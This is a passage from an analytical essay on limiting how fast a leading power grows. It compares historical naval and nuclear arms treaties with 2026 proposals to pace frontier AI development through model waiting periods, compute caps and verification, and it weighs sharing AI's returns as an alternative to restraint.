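The London Treaty of 1930 extended the halt in capital-ship building to the end of 1936 and limited American, British and Japanese cruisers, destroyers and submarines. It also limited the rate of growth. The United States could have 18 heavy cruisers, but it could not start the 16th until 1933, the 17th until 1934 or the 18th until 1935. With 15, it would have 150,000 tons of heavy cruisers to Japan's 108,400. Japan would therefore have 72 percent of the American tonnage, falling to 60 percent once the United States finished all 18. The delay made the treaty easier for Japan to accept, but it only postponed the argument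 about the ratio.

Many Japanese nationalists and officers saw the London Naval Treaty as a betrayal, and in November 1930 a gunman shot Prime Minister Hamaguchi, whose government had signed it. Japan later demanded equality with Britain and the United States. When they refused, Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave the Washington Treaty, which ended two years later.

Britain, France and the United States signed another London treaty in 1936. They dropped the limits on total tonnage, kept limits on the size of individual ships, and agreed to announce their building programs in advance. Japan stayed out and in 1937 secretly began building the *Yamato*, a battleship of about 64,000 tons, compared with the Washington limit of 35,000. The Second World War ended what was left of the system.

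Even so, the main naval powers built very few battleships for about 14 years. The limits ended mainly because Japan no longer accepted the ratio, and cheating played only a small part.

### Nuclear weapons

Later nuclear agreements mostly limited the number of weapons or launchers:

| Agreement | Main limit | How the parties checked | What the limit left open | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
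| SALT I interim agreement, 1972 | No additional long-range missile launchers, with some exchanges allowed | Satellites | More warheads on each missile | Expired in 1977, though both sides largely kept to it for several more years |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | No ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | Inspections on site | Missiles launched from ships and aircraft | The United States left in 2019, accusing Russia of cheating |
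| New START, 2010 | 1,550 deployed long-range warheads each | Inspections and exchanges of data | Shorter-range weapons and warheads in storage | Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in 2026 |
| Iran nuclear agreement, 2015 | Iran's stock of enriched uranium and its number of working centrifuges | International inspectors and continuous monitoring | Limited research on faster centrifuges | The United States left in 2018, and Iran began to exceed the limits in 2019 |

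SALT I shows how growth can continue under a limit. The number of launchers stayed about the same, but the United States roughly doubled its long-range warheads during the 1970s by putting several on each missile.

The Iran agreement comes closest to a rate cap. It limited the number of centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, and so how fast Iran could produce material for a bomb. Together with a limit on Iran's stock of enriched uranium, the cap lengthened the time Iran would need to make enough for one bomb from two or three months to about a year. The extra time was meant to let other governments respond if Iran broke the agreement. But the limits depended on continuing political support, and they began to collapse after the United States changed presidents, as Chadefaux's point about successors would lead us to expect.

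### What a rate cap does to shares

The four actors in the earlier example have 40, 25, 20 and 15 units. The leader grows at 30 percent a year without an agreement, and the others at 5 percent.

| Rule | Leader's share after ten years |
|---|---|
| No agreement | 85% |
| Nobody may grow faster than 5% | 40% |
| Only the leader is limited to 5%, and the others manage 15% | 21% |
| Nobody may hold more than 60 units | 38% |
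| Nobody may grow faster than 5%, but the leader secretly grows 5 points faster | 52% |

An equal cap on growth preserves the existing ratios. This protects the smaller actors from the leader, but it also keeps the smallest at 15 percent while the agreement lasts. A smaller actor that expects to catch up has good reason to refuse, as Japan did when it rejected a permanent place behind Britain and the United States.

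A growth cap on the leader alone is more attractive to followers. But in the example, the second actor overtakes the leader after about five years and can then pull away. The cap would therefore have to apply to whichever actor is ahead. A limit on the amount held does this automatically, because it stops the first actor to reach it and lets the others catch up.

Cheating on a rate cap is hard to notice because it starts small. An actor that secretly grows 5 percentage points a year faster than the cap allows is only 5 percent above its permitted level after one year, but 65 percent above it after ten, because e^(0.05 × 10) is 1.65. In the example, this extra growth takes the leader past half of all resources after about eight years.

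Rivals can catch a cheater that grows faster than the cap allows by measuring its stock from time to time. If they can measure the stock to within 10 percent, they will notice growth of 5 percentage points a year above the cap after about two years. The problem gets worse at higher speeds. A cheater that doubled one more time each year than the cap allowed would have twice its permitted amount after one year.

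### Proposals to pace AI

On July 28, 2026, employees of leading AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development." Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that senior executives had signed. By August 2 the letter had 1,324 signatures, according to Willison (2026). Signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. As Mowshowitz points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the letter asked for the means to slow down later and did not call for an immediate slowdown.

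In September, Amodei (2026) called for an AI slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He argues that AI has advanced much faster since the summer because it increasingly helps to build its successors. He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger if companies used the time for safety work.

Amodei's follow-up essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), outlines possible legislation. It would limit the speed of AI development by making a company wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a much stronger model to improve the capabilities of future models. A government agency could lengthen the wait.

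Such a wait forces companies to do their research with somewhat older models, but it doesn't set a maximum growth rate. Its effect depends on how fast models are improving. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, a 60-day-old model has about two thirds of the newest model's time horizon. If they double every month, it has only a quarter. The wait would therefore slow research more as progress sped up. If each model were needed to build the next, a 60-day wait would allow at most six generations a year, and a 90-day wait at most four.

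Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait, shorter than the recommended 60 to 90 days, and has delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, according to Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Reuters sees the shorter wait as a sign of pressure from investors and competitors.

*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) estimates how much these measures would achieve. The last row of the table comes from *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), which proposes limiting the share of a company's computing power that goes to making AI more capable.

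| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| Starting one training run six weeks late | 2 to 3 days until dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait for every new model | About 2 weeks until AI research is fully automated, and 4 weeks until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
| 60- to 90-day wait for every new model | About 2 months and 3.5 to 5 months, respectively |
| 15% cap on computing power for capabilities research | About a year until an intelligence explosion |

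Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, reach similar results for superintelligence. They attribute the short delay to research continuing with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind. But they use a model from the AI Futures Project, the group that published the other estimates, so their results don't independently confirm those estimates. Lifland also describes his numbers as highly uncertain.

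A cap on the share of computing power used for capabilities research does not cap the rate of growth either. In Larsen and Dean's example, a company devotes 64 percent of its computing power to this research. If that share is cut to 15 percent but the company's total computing power doubles every year, the research will have as much computing power as before in about two years. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) suggests combining a cap with a deployment lag, because the cap slows research at once and the lag has more lasting benefits.

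Other proposals fix a ceiling. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, which Andrea Miotti helped draft, would ban developing AI systems above a set amount of computing power. Capabilities could still grow below that ceiling, because better training methods get more out of the same chips. In *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, felipecalerof prefers caps that rise at an adjustable rate, since nobody knows exactly when a slowdown will be most useful.

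A limit on growth could also depend on how dangerous the research is. IFP's *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D* finds that progress towards automated research is real, but that its risks and its effect on the pace of AI are less well understood. IFP therefore proposes thresholds for risky kinds of automated research. A company that crossed one would have an incentive to move resources to other work, such as new applications.

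### Who gains from a slowdown?

VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that David Sacks called Amodei's November plan regulatory capture, meaning that a company is shaping regulation for its own benefit. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial racing is dangerous, but points out that Anthropic is winning the race and doubts that the industry should police itself. Scientific American reported that skeptics had suspected a business strategy earlier in the year, when Anthropic called for a pause days after filing to sell shares to the public.

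This charge has some support, because an equal cap on growth rates would preserve Anthropic's position. Amodei writes that coordinated pacing would buy time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI." But Parekh (2026) explains in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* that the proposed rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. Smaller developers could catch up while the leaders slowed down. Anthropic's motives also don't determine whether a slowdown would make AI safer.

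Others object that the plan does far too little. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares it to slowing a car slightly in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when the driver should stop. He supposes that six more generations of models might be enough once AI starts improving itself. Anthropic's 14-day waits would then total only 84 days.

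The United States could lose its lead over China in a longer slowdown. In spring 2026 that lead was about eight months. If China didn't slow down, a 126-day delay would use up about half of it, and a one-year delay would use up all of it. Lifland thinks many years of slowdown are necessary, so he wants the United States to pause and try to negotiate an international agreement. Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

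Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, is less worried about losing a few months, because the United States has about nine times as much AI computing power as China, and this advantage matters more as AI does more of the research. The advantage could shrink if export controls failed, or matter less if China pooled its computing power and the United States didn't. A leader that slowed down would also keep some of its lead if Nelson and Phelps are right, because in their equation a follower that only copies can't overtake.

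*AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) describes the same difficulty between companies. Amodei thinks some forms of coordination would need government support because they are legally difficult.

### What would inspectors check?

The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) identifies computing power as one of the most promising things to verify. Advanced AI needs a lot of it, and governments could track the movement of chips or require chips with built-in controls.

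Enforcing a rule about how companies use their chips takes more than counting the chips. Larsen and Dean want each company to log every task its chips perform, with the type of task and the hours of computing it takes, and an independent auditor to check the records. They argue that a basic version would not withstand companies with strong reasons to cheat, but that extra measures could limit the error to about 6 percent. But if a company hid 6 percent of all its computing power, its capabilities research could use 21 percent instead of the permitted 15, which is two fifths more.

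A waiting period needs similar records. Lifland (2026) points out in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that a company could break almost any limit on AI research by using computing power that nobody monitors. For example, it could say that it was holding back a new model while running it on unmonitored chips.

A company could also get around a cap by improving its algorithms. Once it reached its limit on computing power, it could put more effort into using that power efficiently, much as navies built cruisers when they could not build battleships. Its capabilities might then keep growing quickly even if auditors confirmed that it was within the cap.

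Amodei thinks the key to verifying any commitment to slow down is embedded evaluators, outsiders with access similar to an employee's. They can observe research methods as well as chips, and Anthropic has begun working with them. This may reassure Americans more than it reassures China, because a foreign government would have to rely on whatever Anthropic left unredacted, as outsiders did with METR's October assessment.

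## Could sharing the returns replace restraint?

An agreement to grow more slowly makes everyone give up some of what faster growth would produce. A leader could instead keep growing and give other countries part of the returns. This could be cheap for the leader, because 1 percent of an economy that had grown a hundredfold would equal its entire original output. But the other countries would then depend on a leader they could no longer threaten.

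### Income, access, ownership and control

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) describes three ways to share AI's benefits across borders: passing on financial proceeds, widening access to AI systems, and sharing the resources needed to develop AI, such as chips, data and know-how. Ownership and control should be considered separately because they have more effect on who holds power later.

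| What the leader shares | Recipients' welfare | Recipients' future power |
|---|---|---|
| Income, such as yearly payments | Rises at once, and they can buy whatever they need most | Changes little unless they invest the money in something that grows |
| Access to AI systems | Rises where people have electricity and internet connections | Changes little if the leader can cut off access, and more if they have their own copies |
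| Ownership of data centers, factories or company shares | Rises as the assets grow | Rises if the leader can't easily take the assets back |
| Control over how the leader develops and uses AI | Changes little directly | Rises if their votes bind the leader |

Ownership can be worth far more than income. A claim to 10 units of a leader's stock that grows at 30 percent a year would be worth 138 units after ten years, if the leader honored it. If recipients instead got 10 units in cash and invested them at home at 5 percent, they would have 16.

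The essay *Sharing the AI Windfall* distinguishes benefit-sharing, which leaves relative power about the same, from power-sharing, which significantly increases the recipient's power. It calls the line fuzzy, since a large enough irrevocable payment also gives the recipient power. If the United States wanted China to stop developing its most advanced AI, benefits alone might not be enough, because China could fear that the United States would later break the deal and leave it with nothing.

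### How much could recipients enforce?

Suppose a leader promises a follower 20 percent of everything AI produces. By the time the payments are due, the follower has only a 5 percent chance of winning a war, and a war would destroy 20 percent of the prize. In the standard bargaining model, fighting is worth

0.05 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.04

to the follower. It would rather accept 4 percent than fight for less, so the leader can cut its payments to about 4 percent, whatever it promised. In Chadefaux's version of the model, each side pays a fixed cost if it fights. If that cost were 0.2, the follower could enforce nothing.

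The share of the prize that the follower can enforce shrinks as the leader pulls ahead. Suppose the follower starts with 30 percent of the two sides' combined resources, and its chance of winning always equals its share. If the leader grows at 30 percent a year and the follower at 5 percent, the follower can enforce 24 percent of the prize at first, 10 percent after five years and 3.9 percent after ten. But if the prize is everything the two sides have, it grows from 100 units to about 1,000 over those ten years. The follower's 3.9 percent is then worth 39 units, up from 24, so it can enforce a larger payment than before even though it has lost most of its bargaining power.

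A leader might pay more than it has to because it values its reputation or because its citizens want to help. Foreign aid gives some idea of how much more. The United Nations has long asked rich countries to give 0.7 percent of their national income, but Dennis and colleagues note that only five of 31 OECD countries exceeded that target in 2023. Rich countries do give aid that nobody could force from them, but most give much less than the target.

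### Making the promise harder to break

A follower is in a much stronger position if it already holds the assets that produce its share, because the leader would have to fight to take them but could break a promise of payments just by not paying. In the example above, war is worth 0.95 × 0.8, or 76 percent of the prize, to the leader, so it has no reason to start one if it already gets at least that much. A follower whose own assets produce 24 percent of the prize can therefore keep them, but if it relied on payments, it could enforce only 4 percent.

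This protection depends on war being destructive. If war destroyed only 2 percent of the prize, the follower could keep at most 6.9 percent.

Leaders could therefore make sharing more credible by building data centers, power plants and robot factories in the recipients' countries while those countries still have some bargaining power. The assets would have to work without the leader's help, because a data center offers little security if the leader can disable its chips remotely or refuse to replace them. The assets would also have to grow. If they produced 24 percent of total output today and their output stayed the same while the leader's doubled every year, their share would fall to less than 4 percent after three years.

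**Shared control of key inputs.** A follower that supplies something the leader needs can withhold it if the leader stops sharing its returns. If losing that input would cut the leader's income by 15 percent, the leader would rather pay the follower up to that amount than lose the input. The follower loses this leverage once the leader can make the input itself.

Joint production makes each side depend on the other. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes several proposals for international AI laboratories, and *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, by Martinet, Abecassis and colleagues, offers a plan for developing advanced AI jointly. But if the partners fell out, a member with a complete copy of the models and enough chips to run them could carry on alone, while the others might be left with only a legal claim.

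Countries can agree on legal claims to the returns, such as treaty rights or company shares, before anyone knows who will lead, but somebody has to enforce those claims later. Recipients could seize the leader's assets in their own countries, but for everything else they would mostly depend on the leader's courts.

*Sharing the AI Windfall* also suggests escrow, in which the leader deposits something valuable that it loses if it breaks the agreement. A deposit of fixed size would soon be too small if AI grew fast. Suppose the leader deposits $1 trillion and would at first gain $100 billion by breaking the agreement. If that gain doubled every year, it would exceed the deposit after about three years and four months. The essay warns that such devices may all stop working once AI lets a leader break almost any commitment with little harm to itself. Other countries might refuse a deal merely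 because they expected this.

### Coal and steel after 1945

The European Coal and Steel Community is the best-known attempt to make a powerful neighbor's growth safe by sharing it. France had first tried to restrain Germany. According to CVCE's *The International Authority for the Ruhr*, France wanted international ownership of Germany's mines and steel industry, but the other occupying powers found its demands unacceptable. The Allies did limit West German steel production to 11.1 million tons a year, but they were tolerating a rate of about 15 million before they lifted the limit.

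On May 9, 1950, the French foreign minister, Robert Schuman, proposed putting French and German coal and steel production under a common High Authority. He promised that it would supply all members on identical terms and that company ownership would not change (*Schuman Declaration May 1950*). Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg also joined what became the European Coal and Steel Community. *The United States and the Schuman Plan* (2009) describes France as determined to limit German heavy industry's competitive advantages. But the Community did not cap German growth, and the *Treaty Establishing the European Coal and Steel Community* lists the regular expansion and modernization of production among its aims.

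The High Authority had considerable powers on paper, including the power to fine companies. But Alter and Steinberg (2007) find in *The Theory and Reality of the European Coal and Steel Community* that governments and companies regularly ignored its rules.

| Rule or power in the treaty | What happened |
|---|---|
| No cartels, and mergers only with approval | Efforts to break up Germany's concentrated steel industry ended by 1958 |
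| Published prices and no price discrimination | By 1954 companies broke the price rules more often than they followed them |
| No subsidies, with some exceptions | France, Germany and Italy kept helping their own producers with cheap loans, tax breaks or public investment |
| Production quotas in a crisis | Governments refused to declare a crisis for coal in 1959 and first did so for steel in 1981 |

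In 1959 Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg wanted the High Authority of the European Coal and Steel Community to help with a collapse in the coal market. The three largest members, Germany, France and Italy, agreed to aid for Belgium but refused to let the High Authority act, so they shared some income with a weaker member while keeping control themselves.

Legal claims sometimes worked, but slowly. In 1956 Dutch coal producers challenged a bonus that Germany paid its miners. The Community's court ruled against the bonus in 1961, and Germany repealed it in 1964. An economy that doubled every year would have grown 256-fold in those eight years.

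The Community's main purpose was to assure Germany's neighbors that Germany would not dominate them again, and Alter and Steinberg think this assurance remained politically important. They quote the historian John Gillingham, who credits the Schuman Plan with ending the competition to dominate heavy industry and leading to the Franco-German partnership. But the shortage France had feared never came, because American coal was cheap and transport costs fell. Germany never had a strong reason to withhold coal or steel, so nobody found out whether the High Authority could have stopped it.

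Chadefaux cites the Community as an example of states preventing a shift in power by pooling resources. Since the members mostly kept control of their own industries, the example is better evidence that sharing can reassure a neighbor than that it can bind a stronger partner. American troops in West Germany also gave France a kind of security that those trailing an AI leader might not have.

Alter and Steinberg think governments accepted compulsory steel quotas in the 1980s partly because the treaty would expire in 2002. Governments may be more willing to share control for a limited time, but a follower that expects to be much weaker later needs the arrangement to last.

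### Paying a follower not to race

In *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), the leader compensates the follower with technology, and the follower can enforce this by threatening to start racing again. In the model, two states decide in each period whether to do research. Research costs money and may produce a useful discovery, a failure that harms both states, or both. Any new discovery by the leader might turn out to be transformative AI. The race ends when one state reaches it, and from then on the winner gets a benefit in every period and the loser suffers a loss.

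Under the pact, the laggard stops its research. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it gives the laggard one older discovery, so the gap between them stays the same. If either side breaks the pact, they return to competing permanently. While the pact holds, the leader is certain to reach transformative AI first. The laggard gets tested technology without paying for research, and both suffer fewer failures because only one of them is experimenting.

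Whether the pact holds depends on how much ordinary discoveries are worth. If they are worth little, a laggard that is far enough behind will give up research even without a payment. If they are worth more, it will keep doing research however far behind it is, unless the leader pays it to stop. The leader may then pay only if the laggard is close enough to have a real chance of winning. In one of Stafford and Trager's examples, losing the race costs 4 in every later period, winning brings 1, and each ordinary discovery is worth 0.9:

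| Laggard's gap in discoveries | Would the laggard keep the pact? | Would the leader keep the pact? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | Yes | Race |
| 2 | Yes | Yes | Pact |
| 3 or more | Yes | No | Race |

A larger penalty for losing the race can make a sharing deal easier to reach. If the penalty is only 1 per period, the deal fails however large or small the gap between leader and laggard. The laggard would always accept, but the leader refuses to share because it has less to fear from a race.

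Giving the laggard money sometimes works worse than sharing technology. If the leader pays cash, it keeps advancing while the laggard stands still, until the laggard is too far behind to race and the leader can stop paying. A laggard that sees this coming would break the deal shortly before that point, so the leader would stop paying even earlier, and the same reasoning applies at each earlier step until no agreement holds. Sharing technology keeps the laggard close enough to punish a broken promise. By the same reasoning, access that the leader can switch off resembles cash, because the laggard doesn't learn how to build the system. Stafford and Trager also find cases where only cash works, so neither approach is always better.

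The pact can survive poor monitoring. In one version, the laggard can't see the leader's discoveries, so the leader hands one over at fixed intervals. This works for some parameter values, but a run of bad luck can leave the leader with nothing new to share, and the laggard can't tell this from cheating.

Stafford and Trager compare the pact to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which the UN General Assembly approved in 1968. The United States and the Soviet Union at first wanted only to stop nuclear weapons from spreading. States without such weapons insisted on access to civilian nuclear technology in return for agreeing not to build them. About 40 countries could build nuclear weapons, but only nine have done so. It is hard to tell how much the bargain contributed to this restraint, because alliances also protected many of these countries. Some studies find that states that received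 civilian help were more likely to seek weapons.

The model leaves out war, sabotage and compounding. In the model, having more knowledge doesn't help a state make discoveries faster, but it would if AI did the research. Compounding matters for Stafford and Trager's suggestion that a leader could share all its research up to a certain date. As progress speeds up, a fixed delay leaves the laggard further behind, so the pact could fail because the laggard could no longer return to the race.

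The pact also leaves the biggest gain to the leader. Sharing stops when the leader reaches transformative AI. The laggard has received useful technology by then, but it has no claim on what comes afterwards and suffers the harm of losing from then on.

### From the Windfall Clause to current proposals

Under the Windfall Clause, an early proposal from 2020, AI companies would promise in advance to donate part of their profits above a very high threshold, such as a certain percentage of world output. For example, suppose world output is $100 trillion, the threshold is 1 percent of that, and a company pledges 20 percent of any profit above it. If the company made $2 trillion in profit in a year, it would owe $200 billion, or about $24 for every person alive.

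Companies might agree to this because the promise costs almost nothing while such profits seem unlikely. But Dennis and colleagues point out that once a company passes the threshold, the payment could cost it more than its improved reputation is worth. They think companies are more likely to pay if the promise is legally binding from the start.

OpenAI's history supports their concern. It started as a nonprofit and in 2019 set up a for-profit arm that capped investors' returns, with anything above the cap to go to the nonprofit. Dennis and colleagues cited reports that OpenAI wanted to drop this structure to attract investors, and it did so in October 2025. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which lets it weigh the public good against shareholders' interests but doesn't require it to give away profits.

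Governments could collect the money instead. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* considers taxing AI profits to pay for foreign aid, and a public fund that would buy shares in AI companies and distribute the dividends abroad. *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?* (2025) lists other routes, including royalties, international funds and withholding taxes on profits earned in a country. Withholding taxes may be the easiest to enforce, because the recipient country collects the money before it leaves the country.

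Several proposals would share more than income. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2025), in *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework*, combine redistribution with technology transfer and measures to stop dangerous capabilities from spreading. *International Agreements on AI Safety* presents shared AI resources as a reason for countries behind the frontier to join a safety treaty. Bioni, Pigatto and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Global Imbalances in AI*, ask the G7 countries for enforceable guarantees of lasting access to computing power, data, models and platforms. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) proposes controlled flows of computing power, algorithms, data and applications to help developing countries narrow the technological gap. Sharing computing power and algorithms would spread some of what makes AI grow, but the leading countries would have to agree to it.

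### Why leaders and recipients want different terms

Leaders worry that sharing will cost them their advantage or help someone misuse AI. Nobody can recall a model once others have copies. Having more developers near the front could also increase the pressure to skip safety tests. Dennis and colleagues expect sharing to be most contentious when AI matters most strategically, which fits the earlier argument about relative gains. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) warns that governments may treat scientific discoveries as strategic assets. Its example is Canada, where public spending on computing power is meant to keep the value of AI discoveries in the country.

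Recipients worry about dependence. A country that runs its hospitals and tax offices on foreign AI would find it hard to refuse the supplier's demands. A leader could also restrict ordinary trade, then offer to lift the restrictions in return for concessions. The recipient would then have made concessions to get something it might otherwise have been able to buy.

The usual ways to ease the leader's worries make the recipients' worries worse. *Sharing the AI Windfall* suggests that the United States could offer monitored access, models one to three generations old, or access that it can withdraw at any time. All of these would help protect the US lead but leave the recipient with little bargaining power.

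Some forms of sharing avoid most of this conflict. The leader could share narrow systems for medicine or disaster warnings without giving away its general models. Dennis and colleagues suggest starting with digital infrastructure in poorer countries, since about a third of the world's population lacks reliable internet access. Cables and power lines would stay in place even if relations broke down. They would improve welfare a lot, but they wouldn't by themselves enable a country to keep up with the leader.

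### Sharing compared with a cap on growth

In the earlier example, the leader starts with 40 units and the other three actors with 60 between them. Without an agreement, the leader grows at 30 percent a year and the others at 5 percent. The table compares the results after ten years of restraint and of different kinds of sharing.

| Arrangement | Leader's stock | Others' combined stock | Leader's share |
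|---|---|---|---|
| No agreement | 551 | 98 | 85% |
| Nobody grows faster than 5% | 65 | 98 | 40% |
| Leader pays out a tenth of its yearly growth, and the others spend it | 437 | 98 | 82% |
| Same payments, but the others invest them at 5% | 437 | 148 | 75% |
| Leader shares enough methods for the others to grow at 20% | 551 | 372 | 60% |
| Leader shares enough for the others to grow at 30% | 551 | 827 | 40% |

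The cap makes the followers safer but no richer. The payments let them spend an extra 44 units over the ten years but barely reduce the leader's share. Only the transfer of methods both preserves the gains from growth and closes the growth-rate gap. The transfer has to be nearly complete, because the followers need to grow at about 25 percent a year to keep the leader from holding more than half of all resources after ten years.

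Sharing methods alone may not raise growth this much, because using them also takes chips and skilled people. Faster growth everywhere would also put powerful AI in more hands and leave less time for safety work, and a cap would avoid both problems. Sharing and a cap can be combined if the leader compensates followers for accepting limits, as in Stafford and Trager's pact. Chadefaux's theorem also depends on states being able to bargain over the sources of their power.

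In the table, the leader loses nothing in absolute terms by sharing its methods, because it still has them. But it gives up the chance to become predominant, which it may value more than anything the others could offer in return. Timing also matters, because if the leader waited three years before sharing enough for the others to match its growth, it would already hold 56 percent of all resources and would keep that share as they all grew equally.
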